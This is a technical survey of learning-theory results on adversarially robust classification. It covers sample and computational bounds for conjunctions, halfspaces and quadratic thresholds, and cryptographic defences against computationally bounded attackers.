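Robust learning needs many examples even at the threshold. With 1,000 variables, the uniform distribution, 10 flips and ε = δ = 0.05, a conjunction counts as long if it has at least 30 variables, because more than 10 of them are then 0 with probability above 0.95. By this argument, about 10.6 billion examples are enough to identify all the shorter conjunctions, and by the lower-bound argument, half a million are too few. For ordinary learning, about 14,000 examples are enough by the logarithmic bound.

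The positive result extends to *k-decision lists*, which are chains of if-then-else tests, each an AND of at most k literals. The 2021 journal version of *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* covers some of these lists, and the 2022 paper on decision lists covers all of them for every fixed k. k-decision lists include every k-CNF formula, and hence every k-term DNF formula. So, under a log-Lipschitz distribution, the change of representation that makes k-term DNF learnable can also make it robustly learnable against log n flips.

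The proof of the extension uses a list of k-CNF formulas to describe the strings on which hypothesis and target disagree. If one of these formulas has many clauses with no variables in common, log n flips are rarely enough to satisfy them all. Otherwise, fixing the variables of a few clauses shortens all the others, and the argument repeats with k − 1. The bound on the number of examples is polynomial, but its degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k(1 + α)^(2k²). For k = 2 and the uniform distribution, this expression equals 16,384. The algorithm of Gourdeau and colleagues runs an ordinary learner with a very small error parameter, and they ask whether one designed for robustness could do much better.

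They also leave open whether every ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples withstands log n flips under the uniform distribution, though all the classes they have studied suggest that it does. Even an accurate classifier is vulnerable at much larger radii. They cite a result by Diochnos and colleagues that, under the uniform distribution, an adversary who flips on the order of √n bits can raise the probability of a mistake from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, whatever the learning problem.

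### From ordinary hardness to robust hardness

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* also shows how to turn any class C that is computationally hard to learn into a task that is easy to learn but computationally hard to learn robustly. Like the Gaussian task of Bubeck and colleagues, the new task includes the label in the input.

Let k be the number of flips that the classifier must withstand. The construction replaces an n-bit string x with a longer one, which contains 2k + 1 copies of each bit of x, followed by the label c(x). If k = 1 and c(101) = 1, then 101 becomes 111 000 111 1. The new target takes a majority vote in each block, applies c to the result and ignores the last bit. This task has three properties:

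1. Ordinary learning is trivial, because the last bit is the label.
2. With unlimited time, the logarithmic sample bound for C is also enough for robust learning. As k flips cannot change any majority, a learner can decode each string, search C for a rule that fits, and apply that rule to the majority votes.
3. An efficient robust learner for the new task would give an efficient ordinary learner for C. Given labelled examples of C, we can build the longer strings ourselves, since we know the labels, and run the robust learner to get a hypothesis h′. For a new input x, we do not know the last bit, so we write 0 there. The result differs from the correct string in at most one bit, and h′ tolerates k flips, so it almost always gives the right label.

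In the example, we would give h′ the string 111 000 111 0, one flip away from the correct string. So if C is hard to learn, the new task is hard to learn robustly. This holds for both risks, because flipping k bits never changes the new target's label on a string that the construction produces. The one-bit theorem does not apply, because the learner only has to succeed on distributions over such strings. If C is hard to learn even with membership queries, the robust task is also hard to learn with them.

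The repetition code tolerates k flips in a string of (2k + 1)n + 1 bits, which is less than 1/(2n) of the string. Better error-correcting codes tolerate flips in a constant fraction of the bits, as in the construction of Degwekar and colleagues.

C must be hard to learn with every form of hypothesis. The class of k-term DNF formulas would not work, because a robust learner could decode the strings, run the elimination algorithm and output a k-CNF formula over the majority votes.

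If one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom functions, which no efficient program can learn, so a suitable C exists. Whether the reduction needs less than one-way functions depends on what "hard to learn" means. The reduction only requires that every efficient learner for C fails on some target and some distribution. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues called their assumption slightly weaker than the earlier cryptographic ones, citing Applebaum and colleagues for the belief that this kind of hardness is not enough to construct one-way functions. In the journal version, they assume that C is hard to learn on average, and claim only that this is no stronger than the assumptions used in cryptography. They also note that Blum and others had built cryptographic primitives from learning problems that are hard on average.

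The weaker reading is consistent with the theorem of Degwekar and colleagues that tasks that are hard to learn robustly yield one-way functions, because that theorem requires a single adversary that defeats every efficient learner on the same task, whereas here each learner may fail on a different target.

### What queries to the target restore

In the two-bit example, a learner that could query the label of 01 would identify the target at once. With unrestricted membership queries, a learner can also identify any monotone conjunction exactly by flipping each bit of the all-ones string in turn, as in Angluin's method for monotone DNF. But strings far from the data may be meaningless to the person labelling them, as Baum and Lang observed in 1992 with handwritten characters. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) therefore proposes limiting queries to strings within a fixed number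 of bit flips of an input the distribution could produce.

These local queries resolve the two-bit example, but they do not raise the log n threshold for conjunctions. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that under the uniform distribution, 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) membership queries are not enough to learn conjunctions robustly, at any query radius. The conjunctions may contain negations, so the learner does not know which values the variables must take. A conjunction of 2ρ given variables can have any of 2^(2ρ) patterns of negation, and each negative answer rules out only one of them.

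They then give the learner a stronger tool, the *local equivalence query*. The learner submits a hypothesis and a training example, and finds out whether the hypothesis agrees with the target everywhere within λ flips of that example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a string on which they differ. In ordinary learning, random examples can replace equivalence queries. According to a theorem in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a class that can be learned exactly and efficiently with membership and equivalence queries is also PAC learnable with membership queries and random examples. This replacement doesn't carry over to robust learning, because a random example doesn't reveal the labels of the strings around it.

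Whether local equivalence queries help depends on how their radius λ compares with the adversary's radius ρ. If λ is even one less than ρ, distribution-free robust learning of monotone conjunctions is still impossible. Suppose D always produces the all-zero string, and the target is the AND of either the first ρ variables or the first ρ + 1. Both conjunctions reject every string within λ flips of the all-zero string, so no query can distinguish them. But with ρ flips, the adversary can set the first ρ bits to 1, and then only the shorter conjunction accepts.

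If λ = ρ, the learner can check whether a hypothesis is right throughout the ball around every training example. A hypothesis with robust risk above ε fails this check on a random example with probability above ε, so the logarithmic sample bound from ordinary learning applies for every distribution. For conjunctions, the learner is also fast. It starts with all 2n literals and deletes at least one after each counterexample, because a counterexample is a string that the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Once the hypothesis is right throughout a ball, later deletions cannot make it wrong there, so m examples require at most m + 2n queries. For 100 variables and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 2,260 examples and 2,460 queries.

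Gourdeau and colleagues obtain similar results for linear separators. With inputs of n bits and integer weights whose absolute values sum to at most W, the number of queries per example is of order W² log n. With real-valued inputs, no bound is possible in general, because the counterexamples can get ever closer to the boundary. A bound exists if the adversary has limited precision τ, meaning it can only use counterexamples surrounded by a ball of radius τ in which the hypothesis and target disagree everywhere. For inputs of length at most B, the number of queries per example is then of order (B/τ)².

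Answering a local equivalence query requires someone who can find a nearby mistake and knows the correct label there. Gourdeau and colleagues compare this with adversarial training, which adds inputs that fooled the classifier to the training data. But adversarial training usually gives the altered input the label of the original, which is safe only if the alteration cannot change the correct label.

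### Whether the result depends on the definition of risk

One may object that the one-bit theorem is more a result about exact-in-the-ball risk than about learning. For the distribution concentrated near z, with 100 bits that matter and η equal to one in a million, the rule that always outputs the target's label for z has constant-in-the-ball risk of at most 0.0001 at every radius. The distribution on which every learner fails under exact-in-the-ball risk is therefore trivial to learn when risk is measured this way.

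Robust learning remains impossible in the two-bit example under constant-in-the-ball risk, because no perfectly robust classifier exists, whereas under the exact version one exists but the learner cannot identify it. If the first two bits are 11 or 00 with equal probability, both kinds of input are one flip away from 01, and any label a classifier gives 01 is wrong for one of them. Every classifier therefore has a risk of at least 1/2, and the target itself has a risk of 1.

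Gourdeau and colleagues defend their choice by noting that a wrong hypothesis can have a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the target itself. If the target is x1x2 and the inputs are uniform, flipping one bit can change the target's label on three quarters of inputs, so the target has a risk of 3/4, while the rule "always no" has a risk of 1/4.

If no permitted change alters the correct label of any input that D produces, the two risks are equal. The proof of the one-bit theorem then fails, because it uses two possible targets that agree on z and disagree one flip away, and at least one of them must change its label within the ball around z. If the target is known never to change its label within such a ball, a learner can extend each example's label to the whole ball around it. Imperceptible changes to a photograph presumably don't alter its correct label, so the theorem is not evidence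 that robust image classification is impossible. There are also several positive results for arbitrary distributions under constant-in-the-ball risk.

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that requiring a classifier to be correct in an entire ball may be "asking for too much". Their computational reduction does not depend on that requirement, because it holds under either definition of risk.

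## Robust learning when the form of the classifier is prescribed

The hardness results for robust learning described so far hold for every form of hypothesis, whereas Pitt and Valiant's theorems do not involve adversaries and hold only when the hypothesis must have a prescribed form. Their theorems still limit robust learning, because both robust risks equal ordinary error at perturbation radius zero. An efficient method that robustly learned k-term DNF by k-term DNF at every radius would therefore also learn it in the ordinary sense, which is impossible unless RP = NP. The same is true of read-once formulas and Boolean threshold functions.

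Each 1988 theorem is therefore also a lower bound for proper robust learning. But these problems are already hard without an adversary, so the theorems do not show that robustness adds difficulty.

The theorems' implications at a positive radius depend on the definition of risk. Under exact-in-the-ball risk, the target has risk zero, and any hypothesis with low robust risk also has low ordinary error, because each ball contains its own centre. The 1988 proofs therefore apply at every radius. This adds little, since the one-bit impossibility theorem already rules out such distribution-free learners, even with unlimited computing time. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the learner is usually required to succeed only when some rule in the class has robust risk zero. The colouring examples can violate that condition when a single flip is allowed. In the four-element instance, 0111 is positive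 and 0011, one flip away, is negative, so no rule is robust on both and the 1988 argument fails.

### The four-element instance with one flip

Changing the representation makes k-term DNF learnable, but the new representation may behave differently under attack. On the four-element instance, the elimination algorithm produces a 2-CNF formula that accepts strings with at most one 0. This formula fits all the data and differs from the target x2x4 OR x1x3 only on 0101 and 1010, which the target accepts and the formula rejects.

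Each positive example is one flip away from one of these strings. Flipping the third bit of 0111 or the first bit of 1101 gives 0101, and flipping the fourth bit of 1011 or the second bit of 1110 gives 1010. At radius 1, the exact-in-the-ball risk of the 2-CNF formula is therefore 1 on the positive examples and 0 on the negative examples, which are all two flips away from both strings. At radius 2, the risk is 1 on every example.

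A learner that had to output a two-term formula would avoid these mistakes, because the only such formula that fits the data is the target. No term can accept the positive examples of two neighbouring elements, since it would also accept the negative example for their constraint. One term must therefore cover elements 1 and 3, and the other 2 and 4. The term for 1 and 3 can contain only x2 and x4, and it needs both, because without x2 it would accept 0011 and without x4 it would accept 1100. The other term must be x1x3 for the same reason.

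In this instance, the representation that saves computing time is less robust under exact-in-the-ball risk. A single instance does not prove a theorem, and this one depends on the path having only one two-colouring. If we remove the constraint {2,3}, the formula x2x3 OR x1x4 also fits the data, and it rejects 0101. A proper learner could not then tell which formula was the target. Under constant-in-the-ball risk the contrast disappears, because a single flip changes the output of both the target and the 2-CNF formula on all seven examples.

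### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

In the 1988 theorems, the prescribed form makes a fitting rule hard to find, and in robust learning it can also make success impossible even with unlimited computing time. The theorem that establishes this uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can *shatter*, meaning label in every possible way. The rules "positive above t" on the real line have VC dimension 1 because they can give any single point either label but cannot make the lower of two points positive and the upper one negative.

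Without an adversary and with unlimited computing time, a class is distribution-free learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a proper learner is always enough. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove that under constant-in-the-ball risk every proper learner may fail, even when some rule in the class has robust risk zero. They construct the class of VC dimension at most 1 mentioned earlier as follows.

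Suppose that the learner will see 100 examples. Take 300 points whose balls do not overlap. Each rule in the class labels everything positive except one off-centre point in each of exactly 100 balls. No two rules label the same point negative. To shatter two points, the class would need one rule that labels both negative and another that labels only one of them negative. Both rules would then label the same point negative, which is ruled out, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

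Suppose the target is chosen at random and D is uniform over the centres of the 200 balls where the target has no flaw, so the target has robust risk zero. Since every rule labels every centre positive, a learner can tell from an example only that the target has no flaw in that ball. After 100 examples, at least 200 balls remain unseen, and the target has flaws in 100 of them. A proper learner must output a rule that also has 100 flaws. On average, at least 50 of these fall in balls where the target has none, so the average robust risk is at least 50/200, or 1/4. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine such classes for all sample sizes into a single class that is not properly learnable from any number of examples.

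An improper learner can classify the 300 balls robustly by taking a majority vote of any three different rules. No two rules share a flaw, so the vote is positive everywhere, even though none of the individual rules is robust.

Voting also works in general. For every class of finite VC dimension v and every choice of allowed perturbations, Montasser and colleagues give an improper robust learner for the case in which some rule in the class has robust risk zero. It works in four steps:

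1. For every small subset of the sample, of size proportional to v, find a rule in the class that is robustly correct on that subset.
2. Add to the sample all the allowed perturbations of each example, with the example's label. There may be infinitely many, but it is enough to keep one for each pattern of right and wrong answers that the rules from step 1 give.
3. Use boosting, a method that repeatedly increases the weight of the points that earlier rules got wrong. For any weights, one of the rules from step 1 has a weighted error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen rules are right at every point.
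4. Take a majority vote of a small random selection of the chosen rules. For a suitable selection, the vote is still right at every point, so it makes no robust errors on the sample.

The vote also does well on new inputs because a small part of the sample determines it completely. The remaining examples act as a test that the vote has passed. The number of examples required is of order

(1/ε)(vv* log(vv*/ε) + log(1/δ)),

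where v* is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of points and rules. It is the largest number of rules for which suitable points produce every combination of labels. For linear separators, v* is proportional to v, but in general the only guarantee is that v* is less than 2^(v+1), so the bound can be exponential in v. The 2026 theorems of Hanneke and Shaeiri and of Montasser removed this exponential cost.

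None of these bounds counts computing time, and whether the first step is feasible depends on the class.

### Halfspaces

Halfspaces with real weights, unlike Boolean threshold functions, are easy to learn properly. They remain so under constant-in-the-ball risk if the labels contain no errors.

A halfspace accepts x when the weighted sum w·x is positive. Suppose an adversary may change x by a vector whose ℓp norm is at most ρ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate. The adversary can change the sum by at most ρ times the dual norm of w, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), the sum is 7. For ℓ2 changes, the dual norm of w is 5, so the adversary needs a change of length 7/5 = 1.4 to bring the sum to zero. For ℓ∞ changes, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so lowering each coordinate by 1 is enough.

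The robust error at radius ρ is therefore the probability that an input lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within distance ρ of it, so robust learning of halfspaces is the same as the older problem of learning with a margin. The table lists algorithms from two 2020 papers that use this equivalence, *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues) and *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi). All the algorithms output a halfspace, and none relies on an unproven assumption. In the table, OPT is the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius ρ, and b is the number of bits needed to write the numbers involved. The last three rows assume inputs of norm at most 1.

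| Errors in the labels | Allowed changes | Running time | Robust error of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any symmetric convex set with a fast separation test | Polynomial in d, b and 1/ε | ε, for the whole set |
| Each label wrong with probability η < 1/2 | ℓp, for p from 1 to ∞ | Polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/ρ and 1/(1 − 2η) | η + ε, at radius (1 − c)ρ for any constant c > 0 |
| Arbitrary | ℓp, for finite p ≥ 2 | (1/β)^O(p/(ν²ρ²)) times a polynomial in d/ε | (1 + β)OPT + ε, at radius (1 − ν)ρ |
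| Arbitrary | ℓ∞ | d^O(log(1/β)/(ν²ρ²)) times a polynomial in 1/ε | (1 + β)OPT + ε, at radius (1 − ν)ρ |

Montasser, Goel and colleagues obtained the results for no errors and for random errors, and Diakonikolas and colleagues obtained those for arbitrary errors.

If some halfspace classifies every example and all its allowed perturbations correctly, an algorithm with a fast separation test can find such a halfspace in polynomial time. The test takes a point z and either confirms that z is an allowed perturbation of an example x, or returns a plane with z on one side and all the allowed perturbations on the other. The algorithm uses the test to find a perturbation that a candidate halfspace misclassifies, if there is one. That perturbation gives a linear inequality that the candidate violates and every correct halfspace satisfies. The ellipsoid method, which repeatedly cuts down the region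 where a solution can lie, needs only polynomially many such inequalities. The allowed set need not be convex, because a halfspace that is right on every point of a set is also right on its convex hull. Montasser, Goel and colleagues mention rotations and translations of images as possible applications, provided that a fast separation test exists. They also prove the converse result that a fast method for computing the robust error of a halfspace on one example can be used to build an approximate separation test.

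**Random errors.** If all labels were correct, one could minimise a penalty of 1 − s/ρ on each example whose margin s is below ρ, and no penalty above ρ. A wrong label on an input far from the boundary produces a very large penalty, which can move the halfspace away from the correct one. Montasser, Goel and colleagues compensate by giving margins above ρ a negative penalty. For η = 0.1, the penalty is roughly 0.9(1 − s/ρ) below ρ and 0.1(1 − s/ρ) above it. Averaged over the label noise, the penalty for an input on the correct side at distance 3ρ is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.18, and it is the same at distance 5ρ. Distant inputs therefore have little influence on the solution. The problem also stays convex, so a form of gradient descent solves it. The robust error cannot fall below η, because the paper measures it against the noisy labels.

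When errors can be arbitrary, matching the best halfspace exactly is intractable, so Diakonikolas and colleagues allow a slightly smaller radius and a slightly larger error. Their algorithm starts from an online learner, which processes examples one at a time and updates after each mistake. If some halfspace classifies all the examples correctly with margin ρ, the learner makes at most M mistakes, where M is of order p/(ν²ρ²), or log d/(ν²ρ²) for ℓ∞.

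The algorithm repeatedly picks a random sample point that the current halfspace misclassifies and gives it to the online learner. This misleads the learner if the best halfspace also misclassifies that point. But as long as the current halfspace makes more than 1 + β times as many errors as the best one, the best halfspace classifies each picked point correctly with probability at least β/2. A run consisting only of such correctly classified points ends after at most M + 1 picks. The algorithm has no way to detect when to stop, so it tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stop. A run succeeds with probability at least (β/4)^(M+1), and the algorithm repeats it often enough for one run to succeed.

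For a fixed radius, the running time is polynomial in the dimension but can still be impractically long. If ρ = 0.1 and we ignore the constants in the exponents, the factor for ℓ2 is about 2^100, or 10^30. For ℓ∞ with 3,000 coordinates, it is 3,000^100, or more than 10^347.

Proper learners cannot avoid this gap between the norms if the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis states that, for formulas with three literals per clause, it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, under this hypothesis, for some constant ν > 0 no proper learner achieves an error of 1.5 OPT + ε against ℓ∞ changes in time f(1/ρ)·d^o(1/ρ²), times a polynomial in 1/ε, for any function f.

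The proof, like Khot and Saket's, reduces from label cover, the graph-labelling problem. The halfspace has one weight for each combination of vertex and label. The intended solution gives weight 1/k to the label chosen at each of k vertices. Earlier reductions checked a few weights at a time, so the margin was at most of order 1/k. The new reduction adds many weights with random signs. Take k = 100. If the labelling satisfies the constraints, the weights combine in groups of, say, four, which leaves 25 terms of 0.04 with random signs, and their sum is typically about 0.2. If the labels conflict, 100 separate terms of 0.01 remain, and their sum is typically about 0.1. A satisfying labelling therefore gives a larger margin, of order 1/√k. Trying all the labellings takes time exponential in k, which is of order 1/ρ², and under the hypothesis no algorithm can do much better.

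For Euclidean changes, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already given nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Its lower bounds also apply only to proper learners, and it leaves the complexity of improper learning open. A hypothesis of another form might therefore make the task easier, as it does for k-term DNF.

### Quadratic thresholds

With correct labels, an adversary does not make halfspaces hard to learn. Without an adversary, linear programming can properly learn quadratic threshold functions, which accept x when a polynomial of degree 2 is positive. But Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, prove that learning these functions properly and robustly against ℓ∞ changes is hard, even when the labels contain no errors. Unlike the 1988 theorems, this result shows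 that requiring robustness can make a familiar class harder to learn.

The halfspace method fails for quadratic thresholds at the separation test. A quadratic threshold is a halfspace over the variables and their products, but the adversary changes the original variables, so the products do not change independently. Finding the worst change requires maximising a quadratic polynomial over a box, which is NP-hard.

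The hardness proof encodes this maximisation in the data. Suppose we want to know whether a quadratic form q(x) with no squared terms is at most s for every choice of signs x1, …, xn = ±1. The reduction adds a variable z, considers the rule "accept if q(x) − z > 0", and sets the radius to ρ = 1/s. One negative example has x = 0 and z = 2ρ. The adversary can lower z to ρ and move each x_i to ρ or −ρ, which can raise q as high as ρ² times its maximum over the signs. The adversary can change the label exactly when this value exceeds ρ, so the rule is robust at this example exactly when the maximum over the signs is at most 1/ρ = s.

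For example, if q = 120x1x2 and s = 150, the adversary can raise q only to 120/150², or about 0.0053, which is less than ρ = 0.0067, so the attack fails. If q = 180x1x2, the adversary can raise q to 0.008, and the attack succeeds. The maximum is easy to find with two variables, but finding it with many variables is NP-hard. About n² further examples ensure that any quadratic threshold that fits the data is close to the intended one. The rest of the argument follows the method of the 1988 proofs.

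Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the problem stays hard when the learner may make some mistakes. Unless RP = NP, for any constant ε below 1/4, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish data on which some quadratic threshold has robust error 0 from data on which every quadratic threshold has robust error above ε. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a quadratic threshold with robust error at most ε, but at a radius smaller than ρ by a factor of order √(log n). The algorithm replaces each variable with a vector, which turns the maximisation into a convex problem, and then converts the vectors back into numbers with random Gaussian projections. This does not lower the average value of the polynomial, but the largest of the n Gaussian numbers is of order √(log n) times the permitted change, so the radius must shrink by that factor. If NP has no quasi-polynomial-time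 algorithms, any efficient proper learner must lose a factor of at least some fixed power of log n.

The prescribed form matters here as much as it did in Pitt and Valiant's 1988 results. Except in easily recognised instances, examples with opposite labels in the reduction lie more than 2ρ apart. A rule that gives each input the label of the nearest example is therefore robust on all the examples, whatever the maximum of q. This rule only memorises the sample, so it is not a general learner for quadratic thresholds, but it shows that the reduction cannot rule out learners that output classifiers of another form.

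The adversary has to solve the same maximisation problem, so a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. Awasthi and colleagues adapted their method to attack a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU nodes, trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel in images of handwritten digits. They tried it on 800 test images on which a standard attack, which follows the gradient of the network's error, had failed. Their attack succeeded on 244 of them and took about 200 seconds of computing per image.

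## Adversaries with limited computing power

An adversary may have to solve an NP-hard maximisation problem to fool a quadratic threshold. Both robust risks count an input as lost if an adversarial example exists anywhere in the ball, even if no adversary could find it. Cryptographers accept a weaker guarantee. An adversary with unlimited computing power can break any cipher whose key is much shorter than its messages, but such ciphers are still useful because efficient attacks fail. Classifiers might be protected in the same way.

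### Independent coordinates

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that, for many distributions, limiting an adversary to polynomial time does not protect a classifier. If the n coordinates of an input are independent and the hypothesis disagrees with the target on a constant fraction of inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make the hypothesis err by changing about √n coordinates of almost any input. The attacker only needs to query the hypothesis and the target and to draw random inputs.

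Earlier work had shown that such changes exist. For example, a hypothesis on uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits might err exactly on those with at least 5,100 ones, about 2.3 per cent of them. About 98 per cent of strings have at least 4,900 ones, so 200 flips are enough to move nearly every string into the error region. In this example, the attacker only has to turn 0s into 1s. The new result is that an efficient attacker also succeeds when the errors follow no obvious pattern.

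The theorem uses exact-in-the-ball risk and measures a change by the number of altered coordinates. It also assumes that the coordinates are independent, so it does not cover photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related.

### The attack game

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, showed that protection is possible for some other distributions. They define it through a game:

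1. The learner trains on random examples and produces a hypothesis h.
2. The attacker receives a fresh example x with its label y.
3. The attacker may query h and draw more examples, and then submits a string x′.

The hypothesis h may refuse to classify an input that looks tampered with. An attacker who changes x to x′ wins if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and h gives x′ a label other than y. Refusing x′ counts as a successful defence. An attacker who leaves x unchanged wins if h does not output y, including when h refuses, so refusing every input is not a successful defence.

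If h never refuses and the attacker has unlimited computing power, the attacker's highest possible probability of winning is the constant-in-the-ball risk of h. The *computational risk* is at most R if every attacker with a polynomial-size circuit wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. When the learner is efficient and examples are easy to generate, anyone who claims to have broken such a guarantee can prove it by playing the game and winning more often than the guarantee allows.

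### Signed examples

The construction uses *digital signatures*. A signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the secret key, even when given signatures on other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Garg and colleagues start from any task that has an accurate but vulnerable classifier h and build a new task from it. For each example x, they generate a fresh pair of keys, sign x, and attach the signature and the verification key, which they encode with an error-correcting code. The label of x stays the same. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x). Otherwise, it refuses to classify the example.

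If an efficient attacker replaces the signature with another valid one, x stays the same, and so does the output. To change x, the attacker would need a signature on a new message, which it cannot forge. It could sign a new message with its own key, but substituting that key would take more flips than the code corrects. The computational risk is therefore no higher than the ordinary error of h. The classifier contains no secret, so its owner can publish it in full.

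An unlimited attacker can find an adversarial example x′ for h and search for a valid signature on it. Suppose 5 flips are enough to make h fail, the signature has 200 bits, and the encoded key has 8,000 bits and tolerates 1,000 flips. An unlimited attacker then needs at most 205 flips, while an efficient attacker fails with 1,000 flips, even if that is enough to rewrite x completely.

In general, the classifier withstands efficient attackers who flip a number of bits proportional to the length of the encoded key, while an unlimited attacker needs only as many flips as it takes to fool h, plus the length of the signature. To make this gap wide, Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length is a power of log n. Signatures this short require one-way functions that are exponentially hard to invert. Trying all signatures of that length takes quasi-polynomial time, so an attacker can defeat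 the classifier without unlimited computing power.

The guarantee covers wrong answers but not refusals, and an attacker can almost always make the classifier refuse by flipping a single bit of x.

### Which classifiers fail against unlimited attackers

The gap so far concerns one classifier, and another classifier for the same task might withstand unlimited attackers. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the construction to tasks that are already hard to learn robustly, such as the one built from pseudorandom functions inside an error-correcting code, where the first bit reveals the label. With signatures attached, a classifier that checks the signature and reads the first bit is safe from efficient attackers, but no efficient learner can find a classifier that is safe from unlimited ones. A learner that could find one could also solve the original task robustly, by generating keys and signing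 the original examples itself.

When two labels are equally common, a learner that gives every input the same label has a risk of only 1/2, because it is right half the time whatever the attacker does. The paper's claim that every efficient learner has a risk of nearly 1 against unlimited attackers therefore cannot hold in this case.

Gluch and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as showing that no classifier is robust against attackers with unlimited computing power. Anyone who knows the secret key of the pseudorandom function still has such a classifier.

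A simpler example does defeat every classifier. Let x be a single random bit that is its own label, and attach a signature and key as before. An unlimited attacker can flip x and forge the matching signature, which produces a genuine example of the other class. For each key, any classifier must fail on at least one of the two classes, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is at least 1/2. Efficient attackers still cannot forge the signature. But the attack changes the correct label, so it would not count as an error under exact-in-the-ball risk. If the allowed changes never alter the correct label, the target itself is a robust classifier, so no example of this kind can exist, as Garg and colleagues note.

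They also give a task for classifiers that must always answer. Positive examples carry n copies of a valid signature, negative examples carry n copies of an invalid one, and the classifier accepts if at least one copy is valid. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature and has too few flips to invalidate all n copies. An unlimited attacker can forge one copy, so the classifier accepts every negative example and its risk is 1/2. This weakness comes from the acceptance rule. A classifier that requires most of the copies to be valid would also withstand unlimited attackers, since the permitted flips can affect only a small fraction of the copies.

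### What such protection implies

Computational protection cannot exist unless some problems in NP are hard on average. Suppose an efficient learner has risk at most α against efficient attackers but at least β against unlimited ones, with β noticeably larger than α, and that examples are easy to generate. Garg and colleagues use this gap to build a generator of Boolean formulas that are hard to solve on average. The generator trains the learner, draws a fresh example, and writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when an adversarial example exists within the allowed radius. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most about α.

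Combining many formulas into one puzzle widens the gap between the chance that a solution exists and the chance that an efficient algorithm finds one. Suppose α = 0.05, β = 0.45, and the puzzle requires solutions to at least 250 of 1,000 formulas. At least about 450 of the formulas have solutions, so the puzzle is almost certainly solvable. An efficient algorithm solves at most about 50 on average, so it reaches 250 with probability at most about 0.2. Requiring solutions to many such puzzles at once makes the algorithm's chance of success negligible.

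The corresponding result for learners is stronger. By the win-win theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, a task that is hard to learn robustly yields a one-way function. A one-way function requires an efficient way to generate a hard puzzle together with its solution. For learners, the solution is the example's label, which the program that draws and perturbs the example already has. For attackers, the solution is an adversarial example, which the puzzle generator cannot find either. Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions in their construction but leave open whether computational protection also implies them.

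### Unequal computing budgets

Gluch and colleagues proved a theorem that covers the cases between efficient and unlimited attackers. Every learnable classification task has a transferable attack or a defence, and the side that succeeds needs a circuit whose size is roughly the square of its opponents' circuit size.

The square comes from the way the proof combines circuits. The optimal strategy may mix a huge number of circuits, but a small random selection does nearly as well. Against any one opponent, the average result of k randomly selected circuits is probably close to the optimum. As in the logarithmic sample bound, k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of opponents. There are about 2^(s log s) circuits with s gates, so this logarithm is about s log s. The combined circuit contains k circuits of s gates each, so its size is about s², up to logarithmic factors. With a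 trillion gates, ignoring constants, the winning side beats opponents of about 25,000 gates.

The proof treats each input length separately, so a task may have an attack at some lengths and a defence at others. The theorem guarantees only that one of the two occurs at about half or more of the lengths in suitably long ranges.

Głuch and colleagues draw a practical rule from this kind of result. A defender facing an attacker limited to T operations should use about T², and if the defence still fails, that is evidence of a transferable attack. The rule is hard to apply because an attacker with 10^15 operations would require a defender with 10^30, and because the proof shows that a suitable circuit exists without giving a feasible way to find it. A defence may therefore fail only because the defender did not find the right circuit.

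Some simple tasks are easier to defend. One example is learning a threshold t on a long list of numbers, where every number from t upwards is positive and natural inputs are drawn uniformly. The defender keeps its training examples and flags any input between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive. Every mistake falls in that gap, so the defender flags it, however much computing power the attacker uses. With 1,000 examples, the gap contains only about 0.2 per cent of natural inputs on average.

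### Computing after the input arrives

In the defences above, the defender must publish a model before the attacker chooses an input. Gluch and colleagues also study *active* defences, which do more computing after the input arrives. They prove that the extra computing matters for their generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an ordinary defence just below the quadratic gap.

Each input contains one stage of a long computation and a short proof that the stage is correct. No known parallel method can speed up the computation much. A valid answer to stage ℓ is any correct stage from ℓ + √ℓ onwards. Natural inputs come from very early stages, so a model that has stored one later stage can answer nearly all of them. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their stage but still lets the defender compute on them.

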